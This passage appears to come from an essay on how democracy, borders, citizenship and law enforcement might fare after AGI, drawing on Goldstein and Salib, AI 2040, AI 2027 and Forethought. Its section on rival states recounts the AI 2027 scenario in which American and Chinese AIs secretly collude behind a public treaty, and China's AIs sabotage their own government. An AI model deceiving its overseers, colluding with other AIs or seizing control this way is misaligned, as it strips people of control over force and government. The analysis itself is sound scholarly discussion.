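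In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib object that the comparison misuses the idea of a rentier state. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who developed the idea, meant a state that gets its income from abroad and involves only a few citizens in production. A Gulf state owns its oil and can sell it without needing anything from taxpayers, but a government that taxes private AI companies needs their owners to keep producing and paying. Those owners could threaten to shut down, much as workers can threaten to strike.

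This is a good objection to the analogy, but it implies that the government would depend on whoever owns the AIs, which could be a small group. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership, and that if one company owned all the AI labour, voters could expropriate it. Both answers assume a government that already does what voters want. A responsive government and widespread ownership could sustain each other, but so could an unresponsive government and a few very rich owners. Which pair a country ends up with would probably depend on what happens during the transition.

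Beblawi's definition of a rentier state fits some other countries better than it fits the United States. In *AI 2040*, countries outside the central deal receive a share of the wealth that AI produces elsewhere. This money comes from abroad and hardly any of their citizens help to earn it, so the definition fits if their governments receive it. Paying each adult directly would keep these countries from becoming rentier states, because their governments would have to tax people to get any of the money.

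Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state took a large part in oil production and designed taxes that guaranteed it a large income. Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

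Other cases suggest that resource wealth doesn't have to undermine democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They consider whether the curse exists only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong doubted that its examples of Norway and the Congo can show much about institutions, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

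None of these countries could manage without its people. Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors. Its history is evidence that a democracy can survive a large source of income that needs few workers, but it can't show what happens when the state needs no workers.

### Whether democracies could outlast their origins

An institution can outlast the conditions that produced it. Scott Alexander suggested that "legacy democracies" might continue for a while after AGI. Democracy doesn't always need an educated workforce even at the start, since India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when fewer than one in five of its people could read.

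Goldstein and Salib propose a mechanism that might make them last longer, based on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Suppose a country's wealth is 100 and the poor get 20. If they revolt, they have a 50% chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 40% of the wealth. They would get the remaining 60 if they won and nothing if they lost, so a revolt is worth 30 to them on average. To prevent one, the rich have to offer them at least 30.

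But the rich could take the money back once the threat had passed, so poor people have little reason to trust the offer. Giving them the vote solves this problem because voters can keep taxes high after the threat fades, and taking the vote away requires broad consent or a coup.

If AI policing cut the chance of a successful revolt to 1%, a revolt would be worth only 0.6, and the rich would have almost no reason to extend the vote to anyone who lacked it. People who already had the vote would be better protected because coups are difficult. A coup today requires thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate or stand aside, but a coup by AI forces might require only the few people who command them.

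Goldstein and Salib think revolt might not become hopeless, because new technology could also give ordinary people cheap and powerful weapons. They also think AIs with goals of their own might refuse to serve a ruler who gave them nothing. But a government that feared such weapons would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and AIs that bargained with a ruler might bargain only for themselves.

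Goldstein and Salib also rely on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders spend money on by how many supporters they need. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $10 million. A president who needs 50 million votes can give each voter only $200, and would do better to spend the money on something that benefits everyone, such as clean air or a vaccine, if people value it at more than $200 each. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this incentive to weaken in the far future.

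The theory holds as long as votes actually decide who stays in power. If a president could stay in office with the support of only the 15 people who control the AIs, the number of supporters the president needed would fall from 50 million to 15, even if the electorate stayed the same size. The survival of democracy would therefore depend more on who controls the AIs than on what governments need from citizens.

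During the transition, developers could train military AIs to refuse to take part in a coup, and to stay out of a constitutional crisis if the law was unclear. These AIs would replace the soldiers who might refuse an order, and could be more reliable, since soldiers have often obeyed. But somebody has to write the AIs' instructions, and any flaw or hidden loyalty would be in every copy.

People would also need time to do this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption. If governments paused AI for several years, as they do in *AI 2040*, voters would still have some of their old bargaining power while legislators wrote the new rules.

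### What a vote decides when AIs give the advice

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee that controls the AIs gives both major parties' candidates the same help. Some members first argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, since this would benefit voters too. Others reply that voters would also benefit if the opposition could ask. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opponent can get it as well and stop the President from taking all the credit.

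Equal help keeps the committee from choosing the winner directly, but the AI still has a lot of influence. Two candidates who ask the same AI what voters want will probably get similar answers and offer similar programmes. The rule also leaves out smaller parties, and one major party may use the help better than the other.

Control of the AI becomes an issue in the election campaign. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control it instead of the unelected committee that currently does. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and this mostly satisfies the public. Voters know very little about the committee.

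The President sits on the committee with other officials and the technology executives. The full committee must sign off on changes to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. If that means everyone has to agree, a new president could block changes but couldn't make any alone. An election would also settle ordinary matters such as taxes and benefits, but it wouldn't directly remove the executives. In the scenario, the public is expected to demand control of the AI eventually. The committee might then hand control to Congress and perhaps the public, or use the AI to keep it.

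Goldstein and Salib point out that elections can be useful even if voters don't know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This is a strong argument when each government makes its own mistakes, but it is weaker if every government follows the same AI, because voting out a leader doesn't remove the AI that caused the mistakes.

Voting can also combine what many people know. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If they all follow one AI that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 90% of the time. A better AI would raise that figure, but the vote would still be no more accurate than the AI. Several AI advisers from rival companies, as in *AI 2040*, would make voters' mistakes more independent,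 provided the companies hadn't trained them all in the same way.

People could still have good reasons to vote, even if an AI could identify the policy that would produce the most growth. Voters might care more about fairness or their local landscape, and only they can decide how much those things matter to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a weaker form of democracy, in which politicians ask AIs what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. People would still vote, but their votes would have less and less effect on what the government did.

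### AI sovereignty and human policy

*AI 2040* deliberately divides the work of government. Aligned AIs take over what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons, and human leaders keep the "policy layer". If a president attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI that controls them refuses.

Alexander's reason for the division is that if AIs were well aligned, badly behaved humans would be the main danger. Agreements between governments tend to break down. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. By Alexander's count, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI that both sides trusted could maintain an agreement after the politicians who made it had left office.

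The plan would replace the state as the monopolist of force. An American president, for example, could no longer order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. The state would keep its territory and its elected government, which would still decide on schools, taxes and most other things. Whether this counts as the survival of the nation-state depends on which of these features a person cares about, but it would be wrong to call the nation-state unchanged.

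Democracies already put some powers out of politicians' reach. Courts can strike down laws, and independent central banks set interest rates. Neither has an army, so both depend on others to respect their decisions, whereas an AI that controlled the weapons would not need anyone's cooperation.

Turkey's army is a closer comparison. For decades, it saw itself as the guardian of the constitution and left daily policy to elected politicians. It removed governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time it returned power to civilians after a new constitution took effect. Because it held the weapons, it could decide what counted as an emergency.

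The plan would face the same difficulty, because the boundary between sovereignty and policy isn't always clear. If a parliament voted to cut power to the data centres that run the guardian AI, that would be a budget decision, but it would also disarm the guardian. Closing a border or declaring martial law could also count as a matter of either sovereignty or policy. The side with the weapons would settle such disputes, so the plan depends on the AI wanting to leave most decisions to people.

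*AI 2040* acknowledges this condition. The handover comes only after billions of AIs have worked on alignment for years, and a mistake would be hard to reverse. If the AIs are aligned, the arrangement could protect elections better than human armies do, because no losing candidate could use force to stay in office. If they aren't, elected leaders would keep their jobs only as long as the AIs found them useful.

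### Rival states and a world government

Borders have lasted between countries of very unequal power. The American economy is about 13 times the size of Canada's, yet the two countries stay separate without an army on the border. Both gain from trade, and the United States would lose far more by conquering Canada than it would gain.

AGI could make conquest more attractive. Much of a rich country's value today is in its people's skills, which an occupier would lose if those people left or refused to work. An invader with robots could bring its own labour and would need only the land, energy and minerals. Nuclear weapons or other defences might still make conquest too dangerous.

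States could also grow apart much faster than they do now. If two equally large economies grow at rates g₁ and g₂, then after n years the first is larger by a factor of

((1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂))ⁿ

If two states start with economies of equal size, and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%, the faster-growing economy is 10% larger after ten years. At 150% and 100%, the rates in *Introducing Plan A*, it is twice as large after about three years. The slower-growing state would have very little time to find allies or rearm. It would also have a reason to attack early, while it still had a chance of winning, so rapid growth could endanger the faster-growing state as well.

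Most countries wouldn't be in the race to develop AGI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns in *The Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe could become marginal if AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040 and governments haven't prepared. Carvalho describes how this might happen. If a few American companies supplied most of the world's cognitive labour, they could damage another country's economy by withdrawing that labour, much like a general strike organised from abroad. Cheap AI that any country could run for itself would remove much of this threat.

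In *AI 2040*, the United States and China prevent both dangers by limiting growth and inspecting each other's data centres. Axios describes the plan as "spreading power across more companies and countries", but the two governments still hold most of the power, and observer countries keep their borders but have little influence. The Future of Life Institute's contest rules stipulated a balance between great powers, whereas this plan describes what would maintain it.

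*AI 2027* instead describes a scenario in which one side wins. The public peace treaty between the United States and China conceals a private deal between their AIs. The Chinese AI doesn't care about China, and would let the American AI replace the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of the resources in space. Once most chips in both countries run the AI that enforces the deal, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other country.

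When protests break out in China around 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress them. The country still has its borders, police and ministries, but its government has already lost control over the use of force. The world government that forms later mostly formalizes this loss of control.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that any institution could lock in its values permanently, because it would need uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution has ever had. They also see no obvious path to such dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. *AI 2027* describes one, which starts with an American lead in computing power and continues through a treaty that the public welcomes. This scenario depends on several things going a particular way, so it shows that the path is conceivable but not that it is likely.

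Goldstein and Salib imagine a world government that sets only the basic rules for living in peace and leaves everything else to smaller levels of government. Countries could then keep their parliaments and borders, as American states do, but would not have their own armies. This would make war less likely, but people who disliked the world government would have nowhere else to go.

### Citizenship when it decides who gets paid

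Citizenship of a rich country is already worth a lot, mostly because it gives people the right to live and work there. If few people work, citizenship is worth whatever the state pays its citizens. In the published figures for *AI 2040*, an American adult's first dividend is about 37 times the average payment to an adult outside the United States and China, though neither has done anything different to earn it.

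Governments would have less reason to admit immigrants. Today, an immigrant who works pays taxes and often fills a job that employers can't fill otherwise. If the dividend to citizens comes from a fixed pool of AI revenue, each new citizen reduces everyone else's share. Admitting enough people to raise the population by 10% would cut each payment by about 9%. Current citizens might accept that for family members or refugees, but they would gain nothing economically from admitting anyone else.

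Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give some idea of the result. They admit so many foreign workers that citizens are a small minority of the population, but very few of these workers ever become citizens and receive the same benefits. After AGI, a rich country wouldn't need foreign workers, but it might still welcome tourists and keep its borders fairly open while tightly restricting citizenship.

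Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and newcomers generally qualify after a full calendar year. The state originally planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the Supreme Court ruled against this in 1982. Alaska can let newcomers qualify this soon partly because the dividend is too small to live on and the long winters discourage people from moving there. A dividend of $45,000, as in *AI 2040*, would attract far more people, and a national government could refuse them entry, which Alaska can't do to other Americans.

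Carvalho thinks poorer countries would find it difficult to tax AI companies, because a company can put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local branches for using it, which leaves little profit for the local government to tax. Where a person was born could then matter more than it does today, when someone from a poor country can at least move to a richer one for work.

States would also have to decide whether AIs can become citizens. If the United States gave the vote to one million AIs and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber its roughly 270 million adults within nine years. Goldstein and Salib point out that anyone who could afford enough computing power could create voters who shared their opinions, and so buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that act on behalf of a particular person, since that person already has a vote. Other AIs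 could share a fixed fraction of the total vote, or the law could limit how fast they reproduce.

The same problem arises for payments, because an AI that received a dividend could use it to create more recipients. Any state that keeps elections and a dividend after AGI will therefore need a strict definition of a citizen. At present, nearly everyone can rely on birth records to establish citizenship.

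### Enforcement across space

On Earth, the law mostly works by punishing people after they break it. Forethought's main argument in its August 2026 essay on nightwatchmen is that this can't work between galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so if somebody there seized a neighbour's star, the news would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least as long to get back. People in nearer galaxies might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than pay for an expedition.

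If defence is easier than attack in space, most settlements could protect themselves, but Forethought describes some harms that defence wouldn't prevent. Settlers might waste enormous amounts of energy racing each other to unclaimed stars. A cruel civilisation could create suffering on a vast scale behind its own defences. Someone might even trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached without warning and leaving nobody to punish.

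Even very rare disasters become likely when there are enough settlements. If each of a billion settled star systems independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one would be about 63%.

*Celestial Anarchy* takes a more relaxed view of space without governments. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space and from backing their citizens' claims to own it. *Celestial Anarchy* argues that private enforcement could still protect property there, as it sometimes has on Earth where no government would protect it. This is plausible within the solar system, because customers could quickly learn that a company had cheated and stop dealing with it. A radio signal from Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth.

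Reputation is much less useful over longer distances. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in Andromeda, each agree to use some of their resources for something the other values. Andy cheats from the start. Earl keeps his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out, and the news may take even longer to reach everyone else who might trade with Andy.

Forethought's alternative, which develops an idea from *AI 2040*, is to send an enforcer called a "nightwatchman" with the settlers on every probe. The nightwatchman would always remain stronger than anyone in the colony. It would stop people from stealing other systems, building weapons that could destroy the universe or causing extreme suffering. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself. Otherwise, the inhabitants could govern themselves however they liked. They could also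 ask it to enforce contracts like the one between Earl and Andy.

This arrangement separates the monopoly on force from the other functions of today's nation-states. A colony could have any borders and elections it wanted, or none, but it couldn't have an independent army. The arrangement resembles the handover in *AI 2040*, except that a colony would start out with a guardian its people hadn't chosen.

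The colonists would also find the rules hard to change. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen could accept updates from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote on a new prohibition. But collecting votes from Andromeda and sending back the result would take at least five million years. In practice, colonies would mostly live under the rules people had agreed on before the probes left, so a mistake in those rules could last a very long time.

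The nightwatchmen themselves pose other dangers. If they were all identical, one bug could affect every settlement at once. Making them different would reduce that risk but increase the chance that at least one had a serious flaw. They would also have to watch industry and computing closely enough to spot a forbidden weapon, and a government could use the same tools against dissidents. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

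The surveillance might not have to last forever. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, since a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others. But this would also leave people without protection from cruel rulers.
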